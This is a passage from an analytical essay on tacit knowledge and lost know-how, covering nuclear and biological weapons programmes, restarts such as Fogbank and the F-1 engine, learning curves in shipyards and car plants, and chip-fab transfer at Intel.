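MacKenzie and Spinardi also gave three reasons for caution about the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. People now know that a bomb is possible, which Dobson called his team's big advantage over the wartime physicists. Relevant skills exist outside the weapons laboratories, in civil nuclear power and ordinary military engineering. And every well-documented programme had aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, so a cruder effort might need less tacit knowledge. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that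 a small group with the material could build a bomb. He later co-authored an analysis that put much more weight on the need for people with practical experience in several fields. No such group is known to have tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi left the question open.

### Centrifuges and bought machines

Nuclear material has usually been the larger obstacle, so it matters whether outsiders can learn to produce that too. R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that they can, because small teams with modest resources had mastered the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, without foreign help. If he is right, much of the delay in the table reflects the methods and ambitions of the early programmes, and tacit knowledge was a smaller obstacle to centrifuge enrichment than export controls presuppose.

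*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had plenty of information about centrifuges and all the materials they needed, yet many of their machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to an ordinary habit of the people assembling the machines, which nobody had thought to mention. Collins called this kind of omission mismatched salience, and a manual could correct it in one sentence. Carrigan estimates that the engineers lost a number of machines and probably some weeks finding the fault. A long programme contains many such surprises, but a country with money can work through them if most take only weeks to solve.

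Carrigan also found that successful nuclear states rarely hired foreign experts for important work. Most sent some of their own scientists abroad early on, often to civil laboratories, and brought them home to teach others. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would leave for countries that wanted a bomb, but there was no exodus. Iran had sent people to Russia and Pakistan for training, so it is a poor example of learning from documents alone. Carrigan's findings and Kemp's argument are compatible if the foreign training was mostly general. A newcomer may need years of practice in related trades but very little contact with anyone who has done weapons work.

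Equipment that automates a skilled step can shorten the work further. Dennis gives the example of a standard technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to get it to work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Buying equipment has limits, however. Iraq's nuclear programme began in the mid-1970s, had ample money and bought much of what it wanted from Western companies, yet by 1991 it had neither a bomb nor a settled design. MacKenzie and Spinardi stressed its shortage of skilled people. At least some of the delay also came from Israel's bombing of the reactor that may have been meant to supply the bomb material, which pushed Iraq towards a harder route.

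Dennis concludes from the nuclear record that missing know-how is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. It causes more early failures, raises costs, and gives other governments time to react. That seems about right for states, but it applies less clearly to groups that cannot spend ten years and a large part of a national budget on their mistakes.

### Biological programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, disputed the common view that such a group might manage to build biological weapons because they do not require rare material or huge factories. She argued that specialised experience matters more here than elsewhere, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and compared five programmes: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the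 Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) debated the book with her in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had the most resources of any and a 20-year lead over the American one, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved roughly the same results. After an international treaty banned biological weapons in 1972, the Soviet government secretly continued and greatly expanded the programme. In its last two decades, the programme still failed to produce the genetically engineered weapons the government wanted. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the way the state ran it. Planners split projects between distant sites, political officials interfered in the science, secrecy kept teams apart, and frightened staff sometimes falsified their results. Some directors shielded their staff and made progress, but what they learned did not spread to other sites.

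Iraq started with a reasonable scientific base but then replaced many of its professionals with party loyalists. Fear and interruptions damaged the program further, and it never produced a working weapon by her definition, which requires a proven ability to cause mass casualties. Aum Shinrikyo had money and, for a terrorist group, unusually stable conditions. It also chose people for loyalty, and it lost know-how it had built up when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid discovery. All its biological efforts failed, and its leader came to suspect that American statements about how easy biological weapons were to make had been a trick to waste terrorists' time. The sect's 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground used a chemical weapon.

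In all three cases money and literature did not make up for disrupted teams. It is less clear how much of the failure was due to tacit knowledge. A scientist who invents results to please a superior doesn't lack a skill, and a manager who dismisses the experts creates the shortage of expertise himself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge within a programme. Secrecy would do much less harm if people could learn everything they needed from documents, so the damage it does is partly evidence of tacit knowledge, though nobody has found a way to separate the effects of the two.

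Freedom did not guarantee success in the American and South African programmes. American scientists had far more freedom than Soviet ones, but low priority and repeated reorganisation held them back, and the army never got weapons it was happy with. South Africa's director had complete freedom from political control and used it to enrich himself.

Her critics accept that the weapons are harder to make than politicians often claim, but they question what the cases prove. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was as badly organised as she says. He suggested that its size and disorder may have helped by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow, while the Iraqis had nowhere to hide from Saddam Hussein. She replied that Soviet scientists were never autonomous, because every facility had party and secret police representatives, and that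 no single factor explains the outcomes.

Hymans also complained that the book never clearly says when a programme has succeeded. He pointed out that the anthrax accidentally released from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cited the definition in her footnote and replied that the release was an accident with an unfinished product, not a weapon. She is right by that definition, but it suits military purposes better than public health ones. A programme can fall well short of what an army wants and still be extremely dangerous, so her record of failures is less reassuring than it first seems.

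The evidence also has gaps. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, most of what outsiders know about the American and Soviet programmes emerged after 1991, and much of it relies on participants' memories. Five programmes is also a very small sample, given that they differed in nearly every way. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, observed that the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failure with genetic engineering is weak evidence about whether the technique could work for somebody else. The cases are weak evidence about skill for the same reason, since they show what happened to badly run groups using the laboratory methods of their day, and there is no well-run covert programme to compare them with. Lynn Eden, who introduced the debate, asked whether the argument would still hold as newer tools make biological work easier. That question can't be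 answered from historical cases, and researchers have since begun running laboratory trials to measure how much AI helps beginners.

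## Making discontinued products again

An organisation that restarts a product it once made has advantages that the designers of a first atomic bomb lacked. It knows the product works, usually owns the drawings, and may have old samples and retired staff it can consult. If it still struggles, know-how was probably lost with the people and the plant, though bad management can cause the same delays.

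### A warhead material that was too pure

The United States made Fogbank, a secret material for some of its nuclear warheads, in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant with a few machines remained of the original plant.

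The NNSA recognised the danger early. It planned to open a new factory in good time, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and develop a substitute in case Fogbank proved too difficult. But it stopped funding the pilot plant in 2003, when other warheads took priority, and resumed only in 2004. It also dropped the substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, although it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

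The factory opened about a year late, in roughly the spring of 2006. In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with the final batches and started an emergency effort called "Code Blue", involving the design laboratories and production plants. The effort failed to meet the deadline, and the first refurbished W76 was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

Los Alamos explained the cause in a 2009 article in its weapons journal, which The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises. The process that staff had reconstructed from historical records made a purer product than the original, but Fogbank needed one of the impurities to work as intended. The original makers hadn't known that this impurity mattered, so they had never written it down or tested for it. Once the new team understood this, it changed the process to keep the impurity and began to monitor it.

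This is what Collins called unrecognised knowledge. Better records would not have mentioned the impurity, and the retired workers could not have warned anyone about it. The old factory got it right only because it kept working in the same way. After chemists identified the impurity, it became part of a specification that a newcomer could follow as well as a veteran.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, but most of this did not go on relearning the process. The NNSA spent $22 million on solving the production problems, $23 million on reviving the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited. (Some accounts give a total of $92 million, apparently by counting the substitute twice.)

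The year's delay is also poor evidence of how hard Fogbank was to relearn. The NNSA had estimated that its staff would need two years in the new factory to perfect the process. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reports that the agency had been making the material successfully since the spring of 2008, about two years after the factory opened, so the estimate was about right. But the factory had opened late, and GAO observed that this matched the programme's delay almost exactly. The builders had lost time in a dispute over safety rules, which the manager of the warhead programme had no authority to settle. Some of the lost time may also reflect lost know-how about building factories, because the site had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years.

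Nearly everyone who described the episode had a reason to make the loss seem larger or smaller. The NNSA, whose competence was in question, denied having forgotten the recipe but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. Advocates of new warhead designs cited Fogbank as a reason to stop refurbishing old ones. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which looks forward to disarmament, replied that the NNSA had only needed to give the material some emphasis. That understates the difficulty, since the emergency effort missed its deadline. But the NNSA did manage to make the material again, and considered the new version at least as good as the original.

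### Taking a Moon rocket's engine apart

NASA had much better records of the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. Ars Technica's *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 “moon rocket” engine back to life* (2013) reports that dozens of the engines survive in museums and storage and that every design document is still on file, contrary to a popular story that NASA lost the plans. But nobody at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had any real experience with kerosene engines of that size. When NASA began to consider such engines for a new heavy rocket, two young engineers at Marshall, Nick Case and Erin Betts, asked to take an F-1 apart. Their engine dated from 1968 and had been meant for a Moon mission that NASA cancelled.

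They found that workers had built each engine by hand, with thousands of welds, and that each had quirks the drawings did not show. Workers had drilled the hundreds of holes in the plate that sprays fuel into the combustion chamber. At one hole, Case could see where someone had started in the wrong place, stopped, and moved the drill over to finish. The 1960s team would have flown that engine. Betts said one aim of the work was to learn which imperfections an engine could tolerate, and a drawing of a perfect part doesn't contain that information.

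The original engineers had not fully understood the F-1 either. Like the laser builders, they made it work without a reliable theory. Early examples blew up on the test stand because the burning propellant began to oscillate violently. The engineers stopped this by attaching small barriers, called baffles, to the spray plate. They used trial and error to find a layout that worked, and never learned whether it was the best one.

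Case and Betts had measuring equipment that the 1960s engineers lacked. A contractor projected stripes onto each part and photographed them with two cameras, and software calculated the part's shape from the way the stripes fell. Small stickers placed at random on the surface let the software join the pictures together. The resulting computer model covered the whole engine, inside and out, and was accurate enough to show soot on the turbine blades. Scanning also helped the team replace missing tools. One bolt needed its own adapter, so the team scanned the bolt and printed the adapter in metal in less than half a day.

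In January 2013, NASA engineers fired the gas generator from a second engine, which had been on display at the Smithsonian. The generator is a small rocket whose exhaust drives the pumps that feed the main engine. Every seal and gasket had hardened or rotted, and the team had to work out replacements because plastics had changed so much since the 1960s. NASA said in *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion* that the tests would take the generator beyond its Apollo-era limits. Three years later, NASA 3D-printed a new generator and ran it on the same stand to compare the two.

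NASA had no use for an F-1 for 30 years, because the Space Shuttle used different engines. Ars Technica is therefore wrong to conclude that NASA needed more than the blueprints just because it had not already rebuilt the engine. The tests also did not settle whether a factory could make the engine again, since nobody tried to build a whole one. Two companies proposed an updated version for the new rocket, but NASA kept solid-fuel boosters.

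The proposal suggests that a rebuilt engine would not have required all the old skills. R. H. Coates, a senior engineer on the team, said that a modern designer would look at precision casting instead of the thousands of welds. A manufacturer that used casting would need people who understood it, but might not need to recover the 1960s welders' skills.

### A shipyard after a long gap

With Britain's new Astute class, the shipyard at Barrow was trying to design and build nuclear submarines again, as it had for decades, rather than copy an old product. RAND, an American research organisation, studied the programme for the British Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011). When the government signed the contract in 1997, almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class, the Vanguard. Employment at the yard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The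 yard had kept some of its designers busy with surface ships, but these were much simpler than submarines, and work on them now competed with Astute for the same people.

Know-how had also disappeared outside the yard. Planners had expected to reuse many parts from earlier submarines, but most were no longer available because the suppliers had left the industry when orders stopped. The ministry had cut its staff at Barrow from 50 to four and given responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine.

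The ministry expected three-dimensional design software to save labour, but it raised costs because the yard's version suited simple ships and Britain had few designers who could adapt it to a densely packed submarine. Earlier drawings had left a lot out, and experienced craftsmen had decided for themselves how to build what they saw. The new drawings replaced this tacit knowledge with specified steps, and work on the shop floor slowed while the craftsmen learned to follow them and the designers adjusted the drawings to suit the workforce.

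By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late. In 2003 the ministry arranged for help from General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. Electric Boat had already learned from its own programmes how much work it takes to adapt design software to submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers joined the work, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard's workers to fit out hull sections while the sections stood on end. An Electric Boat employee eventually ran the whole project at Barrow.

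The design then began to make progress, and the first boat entered the navy in August 2010. An official estimate in 2009 put delivery 57 months behind schedule and the cost £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original contract price. Lost skills account for only part of this. The contract paid the yard by the amount of pipe and cable installed, so workers installed both before the design was complete and later had to rip them out. The yard had also changed owners three times in less than five years. RAND did not estimate how much of the delay each cause produced. It advised including the cost of a gap in the plan, but did not conclude that governments should always avoid gaps, since keeping a yard busy also costs money.

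### Instant film without the old ingredients

The Impossible Project had most of the people and equipment that Barrow lacked, but it could not buy the materials. Polaroid announced in 2008 that it would stop making instant film. Florian Kaps, an Austrian entrepreneur, and André Bosman, a manager at Polaroid's last film factory in Enschede, the Netherlands, set up the Impossible Project to keep making it. They bought the factory's machines for about $3.1 million and hired about ten former employees.

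Instant film is difficult to make because the chemistry of a darkroom has to happen inside each picture. As the photograph leaves the camera, rollers burst a pod of paste and spread it between thin layers of chemicals, which must react in the right order while the picture is in daylight. Polaroid had relied on other plants and suppliers for many of these materials, and some were no longer made. The new company therefore had to invent a different film that could be made on the old machines and used in the old cameras.

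The Impossible Project sold its first black-and-white film in March 2010, less than two years after the Polaroid factory closed. Photographers had to shield each picture from light as it left the camera, and the results varied. The early colour film could take half an hour or more to develop, while Polaroid's had taken minutes. The company spent years improving both films. In 2017 its largest shareholder bought the Polaroid brand, and the company later took the Polaroid name.

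The machines at Enschede contained some of Polaroid's know-how, which helps explain how such a small staff produced any film at all. But the machines suited particular ingredients, and the staff could not learn from them how to replace those ingredients. Customers bought the flawed film, partly because they liked its unpredictability, and the sales gave the company an income while it learned. The NNSA could not accept flaws in the same way, because it could not test its warhead.

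### What slowed each restart

| Product | What survived | What was missing | Time and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Some records and a pilot plant | Most of the staff, the factory, and any awareness that the impurity mattered | About eight years from the decision, two of them in the new factory; $69 million in extra costs | The original material, with a substitute in development |
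| F-1 engine | Design documents, whole engines and some retired engineers | A record of the handwork, special tools and usable seals | A small project that fired one component | A computer model and a working component |
| Astute | The yard and a much smaller workforce | Many designers, suppliers and experienced managers | 57 months late; £1.35 billion over the contract price | A new class of submarine |
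| Instant film | The machines and about ten former employees | Many of the original materials | Under two years to a first film and years more to a good one; $3.1 million for the machines | A new film for the old cameras |

The most direct remedy was to hire people who still had the skill, but this required someone else to have kept using it. Britain could turn to Electric Boat because the United States had kept building submarines. MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented depends on everyone having stopped making them, and none of these restarts tests that case.

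When nobody had the missing knowledge, modern measurement sometimes made it possible to recover it. Chemists found the impurity in Fogbank, and scanners recorded shapes missing from the F-1 drawings. Better simulation also helped. In 2000, Los Alamos could not show with its computer models that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because it had been through nuclear tests. By 2007, the models had improved enough to make the substitute a realistic option. This supports the view that tacit knowledge is a delay, because people recovered know-how that its original owners could not have explained.

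An AI good at choosing experiments could have shortened some of these delays. The Fogbank pilot plant existed throughout, and well-chosen trials there might have exposed the impurity problem before the factory opened. But the AI would still have had to persuade the NNSA to keep paying for the pilot plant, and it could not have made Fogbank in quantity until the builders and safety officials had finished. At Barrow, the new software at first made matters worse because nobody there had the experience to use it well.

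These restarts are also skewed towards successes, since people tend to write about products that came back. The NNSA was less successful with a key material for another weapon, the B61 bomb. GAO found that the agency spent $11 million developing an improved replacement but could not produce one that met the requirements. The agency finished on schedule only because the military dropped a requirement, reduced the number of bombs, and let it reuse material from bombs it was dismantling.

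## Learning by making ships, airliners and cars

The restarted products suggest that factories lose know-how when production stops, but in each case several other things also went wrong. Economists have tried to measure how this know-how grows and fades, using records of the labour or defects in thousands of ships, aircraft and cars. Their main tool is the learning curve, the regular fall in cost, labour or defects per unit as cumulative output grows.

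Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the classic version in 1936. He plotted the cost of aeroplanes against the number built and found that the labour in each fell by about 20% whenever the cumulative total doubled. The form most people use today is

cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(−b)

where b measures how steep the curve is. If each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The hundredth aircraft costs 100^(−0.32) times as much as the first, or about 23%. The factory gets its first 20% saving by building just one more aircraft, but after the hundredth it has to build another hundred to save the next 20%.

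*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, an American thesis from 1967, explains that Wright's own formula gave the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far. With that formula, the same 20% curve puts the hundredth aircraft at about 15% of the cost of the first. Defence analysts still rely on such curves to predict what military aircraft will cost, according to Ahern and Ritschel (2025).

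The curve does not explain why costs fall. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright offered three explanations: workers improve with practice, a longer run spreads the cost of setting up machines over more aircraft, and better tooling lets a factory use less skilled labour. Only the first is clearly about learning, so a steep curve is not by itself evidence of much tacit knowledge.

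### How much did the shipbuilders learn?

For decades, the best evidence that experience makes factories more productive came from the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards built during the Second World War. They completed 2,458 between December 1941 and December 1944, many of them in new yards with workers who had never built a ship. Output per hour of labour rose by roughly 40% a year. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping tried to isolate the effect of experience. After allowing for labour and capital, he estimated that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output raised its productivity by 11% to 29%.

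Rapping had poor figures for capital. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records from the National Archives to work out how much the yards had invested in equipment. Including these figures markedly changed the estimated rate of learning, because some of the gains attributed to experience had come from new machinery.

Thompson also found that part of the yards' gain came from building worse ships. He measured quality by the risk of serious fractures, which some Liberty ships developed, endangering their crews. In a 1997 draft, he had attributed virtually all of the improvement at Calship, one of the largest yards, to causes other than learning by doing. In the published paper, he claims only that earlier studies had overstated learning, which seems safer given how much the estimates depend on the capital figures.

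This makes the Liberty ships weaker evidence that physical production requires long practice. A planner with enough money could have installed the extra machinery at the start, but someone would still have had to know which machinery the yard needed.

### What a factory forgets

A simple learning curve assumes that a factory keeps everything it has learned. To allow for organisational forgetting, the loss of production know-how when output stops or people leave, economists replace the running count of units with a stock of experience that shrinks unless new production tops it up:

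experience next month = d × experience this month + output this month

Here d is the share of experience that survives each month. If d is 0.95 and production stops for a year, 0.95^12, or about 54%, of the experience remains. On a 20% curve, losing the other 46% makes the first unit after the halt cost only about 22% more than the last one before it.

The formula also implies a limit to learning. At a steady rate of production, experience levels off at output ÷ (1 − d), or 20 months' output when d is 0.95, because the factory is then losing experience as fast as it gains it. If it permanently cuts production to a quarter, its experience gradually falls to a quarter too, and on a 20% curve its unit cost eventually rises by about 56%.

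Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this idea to the Liberty shipyards in 1990. They estimated that only about 75% of a yard's experience carried over from one month to the next, which would leave about 3% after a year without production. They found no sign that worker turnover explained the loss. The estimate is hard to believe if taken literally, because a yard reopening after a year would have had to start almost from scratch.

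Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, repeated the exercise with better data from the archives. He could account for changes in each yard's mix of ships better than the earlier study could. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more labour, which can look like forgetting to someone who overlooks the switch. Thompson's estimates of forgetting were much smaller, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

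The best-known evidence for forgetting in peacetime comes from the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed delivered about 40 a year in 1973 and 1974, but fewer than ten in 1978, after airlines cut their orders. Production then picked up. Lanier Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), showed that the labour needed for each aircraft fell at first, as Wright's curve predicts, but later rose. An ordinary learning curve cannot produce that rise, because it depends on cumulative output, which never falls. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained about 96% of its experience each month, or 61% over a year. He also found that experience with the original TriStar carried over only partly to a later, shorter version.

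Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argued that simpler causes explain the rise at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, a competitor of Lockheed, and knew what happened on an assembly line when orders changed. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes the causes they added to the model: strikes, parts shortages, and airliners grounded for maintenance. Groundings matter because the airline may demand that the manufacturer take a replacement part from an aircraft it is still building. With these causes included, the model closely tracked the cost of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80.

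They also looked at what happened after strikes, during which supervisors and managers had done some of the production work. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, so the workers had apparently forgotten a little, but the organisation had kept almost all of its knowledge.

A strike is a weak test of forgetting, though, because the same people come back after a fairly short time, whereas the TriStar slump lasted for years. Kleiner and colleagues also had no figures for Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Their work probably means Benkard's estimate is too high, but it does not rule out forgetting at Lockheed.

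The table shows how much these estimates differ in practice. The costs all assume a 20% learning curve rather than the one each study estimated.

| Case | Experience kept each month | Experience left after a year's halt | Unit cost after the halt, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 95% | 54% | 1.2 times |
| Liberty ships, Argote, Beckman and Epple | About 75% | About 3% | 3 times |
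| Liberty ships, Thompson | Possibly 100% | Possibly 100% | Possibly no change |
| TriStar, Benkard | About 96% | About 61% | 1.2 times |

A year's halt would be disastrous only if the first Liberty ship estimate were right, and later evidence has weakened that estimate more than any of the others.

### Seventy defects per car

None of these studies could show what the workers and managers had learned. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, got much closer, because a large carmaker gave them a year of records from one assembly plant. The plant's computers had logged any problems with each of about 190,000 cars at several hundred points on the line. The company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line and put the workers into teams. The plant's equipment then stayed almost the same all year, which removes the difficulty that Thompson had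 found in the shipyards.

In mid-August, when the plant began making more than 100 cars a week, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. The decline closely followed a learning curve with an exponent of about 0.3, so defects halved each time cumulative output grew tenfold. Inspectors who examined a random sample of finished cars found a similar improvement, which suggests that workers weren't just reporting fewer problems as they got used to them.

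A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers were new to the line and had trained only by watching the first shift for a week. They began with slightly fewer defects per car than the first shift was making at the time. If the knowledge had been held by the first shift's workers, the newcomers should have begun with about 70 defects per car. A week of watching may have taught them a good deal, but it can hardly explain why they did better than the people they had watched.

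Data on absences support the same conclusion. On days when more workers than usual were missing from a department, its defects rose only slightly. Levitt and colleagues estimated that reducing absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have cut defects by only about 1%.

The plant had a routine for turning what workers noticed into changes that would remain after they left. Each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came by to fix those they could at a reasonable cost. If a worker noticed that a part was hard to fit, an engineer might adjust the tool, and the next person to use it would benefit without knowing there had been a problem. In the published version, Levitt and colleagues (2013) concluded that workers were important in passing on what the plant learned, but that most of the knowledge did not stay with them.

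This is the last of Collins's three routes by which difficult procedures become routine, building the know-how into equipment. It also suggests that people could have written down much of the knowledge the plant lacked in August, if they had had it. Nobody had withheld it, and little of it seems to have depended on manual skill. The company did not know where the new line would go wrong until cars were moving along it. It had built a few dozen prototypes a week beforehand to find the worst problems, but the first proper cars still had 70 defects each.

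The knowledge was also quite specific to the product. Seventeen weeks into the year, the plant added a second model with the same basic structure but different parts and styling. The new model started with far more defects than the old one had by then, and took four weeks to catch up. A third, more specialised model was added 13 weeks later and never caught up. It averaged about 16 defects in the last 12 weeks, compared with about 8 for each of the others. Its launch also raised defects on the original model by almost 30% for a few weeks, perhaps because it took up the time of the people who fixed problems.

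So new workers in the same jobs needed almost no extra learning, but existing workers needed a lot when the car changed slightly. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if the know-how were mainly a personal skill built up through years of practice. But this was only one plant, and carmakers have spent a century dividing assembly into jobs that a newcomer can learn quickly. A shipyard or a weapons laboratory might depend much more on particular people.

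### Does output cause the improvement?

Learning curves can mislead when used to predict the effect of more production. Falling costs can also cause output to rise, because cheaper products sell better. Technology also improves over time for reasons unrelated to one factory's output, and this outside progress is hard to separate from learning through production when output grows steadily. If cumulative output grows by a fixed percentage each year, a learning curve predicts that cost will fall by a fixed percentage each year, but steady outside progress would produce the same pattern.

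Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used the war to get round this problem. The American government ordered ships, aircraft and other weapons because it needed them, largely regardless of whether they were getting cheaper. INET Oxford, an economics research institute, explained in a summary of the work that production also rose and then fell, so output, accumulated experience and time did not all move together. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) reports that, across an unusually large collection of wartime products, experience and a general trend over time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

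In the car plant, by contrast, defects fell with the number of cars built, not with the passage of time. The two results are compatible, because a single plant with fixed equipment had less chance to benefit from outside progress in one year than the whole munitions industry had in several. But even in the plant, building cars did not produce the improvement by itself. Levitt and colleagues describe production experience as an opportunity that managers have to exploit. They also mention that the link with output may be incidental. A sensible manager runs a new line slowly while people find the faults and speeds it up as the faults disappear, so output and quality would rise together even if the improvement came from the effort put into solving problems.

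Individual products became cheaper to make as wartime production runs went on, but US manufacturing as a whole became less efficient. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* reports that the sector's total factor productivity, its output relative to all the labour and capital it used, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. Both were possible because a factory that switches from a familiar product to a new one returns to the high unit costs at the start of the learning curve, as the car plant did with each new model, and a great many factories were switching at once in those years.

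### A learner whose copies share everything

If AI systems ran factories, each copy might immediately know whatever any other copy had learned. The car plant suggests that this would be a smaller advantage over people than it seems, at least within one factory, because the second shift received nearly all of the first shift's knowledge in a week.

The gain would be larger across factories. If ten plants launched the same car and pooled everything they learned, each would have ten times the experience it could get alone, and on the car plant's curve it would have about half the defects at any given date. To reach that level, the ten plants together would still need to build about as many cars as one plant would alone. This estimate is optimistic, because workers can't apply lessons from one car to others being built at the same moment, and because plants differ. For example, a lesson about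 one plant's badly aligned machine is no use to a plant whose machine is straight.

Perfect memory would also help, though less than one might hope. The weekly data from the car plant imply that it retained 96.5% of its experience each week, but the margin of error includes no forgetting at all. If that figure is right and the plant had made the same number of cars every week, a plant that forgot nothing would have ended the year with about twice the usable experience and about a fifth fewer defects. The daily data suggest faster forgetting, which would raise the reduction in defects to just over a third. Better memory would not fix a parts shortage or replace a supplier that had closed.

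An AI might be able to learn more from each unit than people did. The learning curve does not rule this out, because it measures how much people and their managers learned from a given number of ships or cars, not how much there was to learn. Problems sat on the car plant's whiteboards for up to two weeks. An AI manager could have read them within seconds, but it would still have needed somebody to change the tool. The plant's records suggest that noticing problems was not the main difficulty. Computers logged the defects from the start, about a fifth of the points on the line produced most of them, and many of those points were still the worst at the end of the year. Levitt and colleagues do not report why. Some of those jobs may have been inherently awkward, or managers may have decided that fixing them would cost more than it saved.

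## Moving chip production from one factory to another

Chip makers often have to get one factory's know-how working in another, because a company with a successful chip factory, or fab, usually wants more of them. A fab turns thin discs of silicon, called wafers, into chips by adding patterned layers of insulating and conducting material. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) found that the processes of the mid-1990s had more than a hundred main steps, made up of hundreds of smaller operations, and that the development of many steps relied on "art and know-how rather than science". Today's leading processes have many more steps.

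A company that moves its own process to a new factory has all the documents and can send the engineers who wrote them. If the new factory still has trouble making the chips, secrecy is unlikely to be the reason.

### How small faults add up

Yield is the share of chips that work. If a process has 500 operations and each leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed, only about 61% survive all 500. If each operation leaves 99.99% unharmed, about 95% survive.

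Engineers often estimate yield from the number of defects on the wafer:

yield = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Multiplying them gives the average number of fatal defects per chip, and the exponential gives the chance that a chip has none, provided that defects fall at random. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, cutting D from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the yield from 61% to 90%. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so each good chip becomes about a third cheaper. Large chips suffer much more. At 8 square centimetres, roughly the size of the biggest AI processors, the same improvement raises the yield from 2% to 45%. (Real defects tend to cluster, which spoils fewer chips than the formula predicts, and designers of large chips include spare circuits.)

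Appleyard and colleagues estimated what poor yields cost eight producers of a memory chip. The average chip cost about $15 before yield losses. Because of its poor yields, one early producer paid almost $14 more for each working chip than the producer with the best yields at the time.

The operations also affect one another. Five hundred operations form 124,750 pairs, and nobody has a model that covers them all. As chip features shrank, Intel's engineers found that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water had begun to affect the results. In one case the length of an electrode's cooling hose had a catastrophic effect, much as the length of a wire could stop a TEA laser from working. Engineers can specify the length of a hose only if somebody suspects that it matters.

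### Copy Exactly

Intel had trouble with manufacturing well before this. Craig Barrett, who ran its factories and later the whole company, recalled in a talk at Stanford that Japanese companies were beating it badly in the mid-1980s. In *Copy Exactly*, Barrett (2009) described taking planeloads of staff to Japan to tour factories. After about two years, they concluded that the Japanese were applying statistics and engineering discipline, and doing nothing very sophisticated or secret. Intel then taught the same methods to its entire workforce.

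Intel had about six large plants that nominally ran the same technology, but each manager chose the equipment and recipes, and Barrett said that moving a product between plants was "next to impossible". By Intel's account, when it transferred a process whose smallest features measured one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), the first new factory roughly matched the development line. The next two factories changed the process to suit their existing equipment and habits, then needed several months of emergency work to catch up, by which time the first had moved further ahead. With the next process, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and its yields took about a year to match. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998), an Intel paper, attributes the limited output during the one-micron transfer to "uncontrolled engineering innovation".

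In the early 1990s Intel adopted a policy called Copy Exactly. A new factory had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless this was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming advantage. The policy covered machines, settings, software, materials, and even the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. Suppliers had to introduce product improvements on the development line first. Intel executive Craig Barrett said that the company's factories eventually had the same paint and floor tiles.

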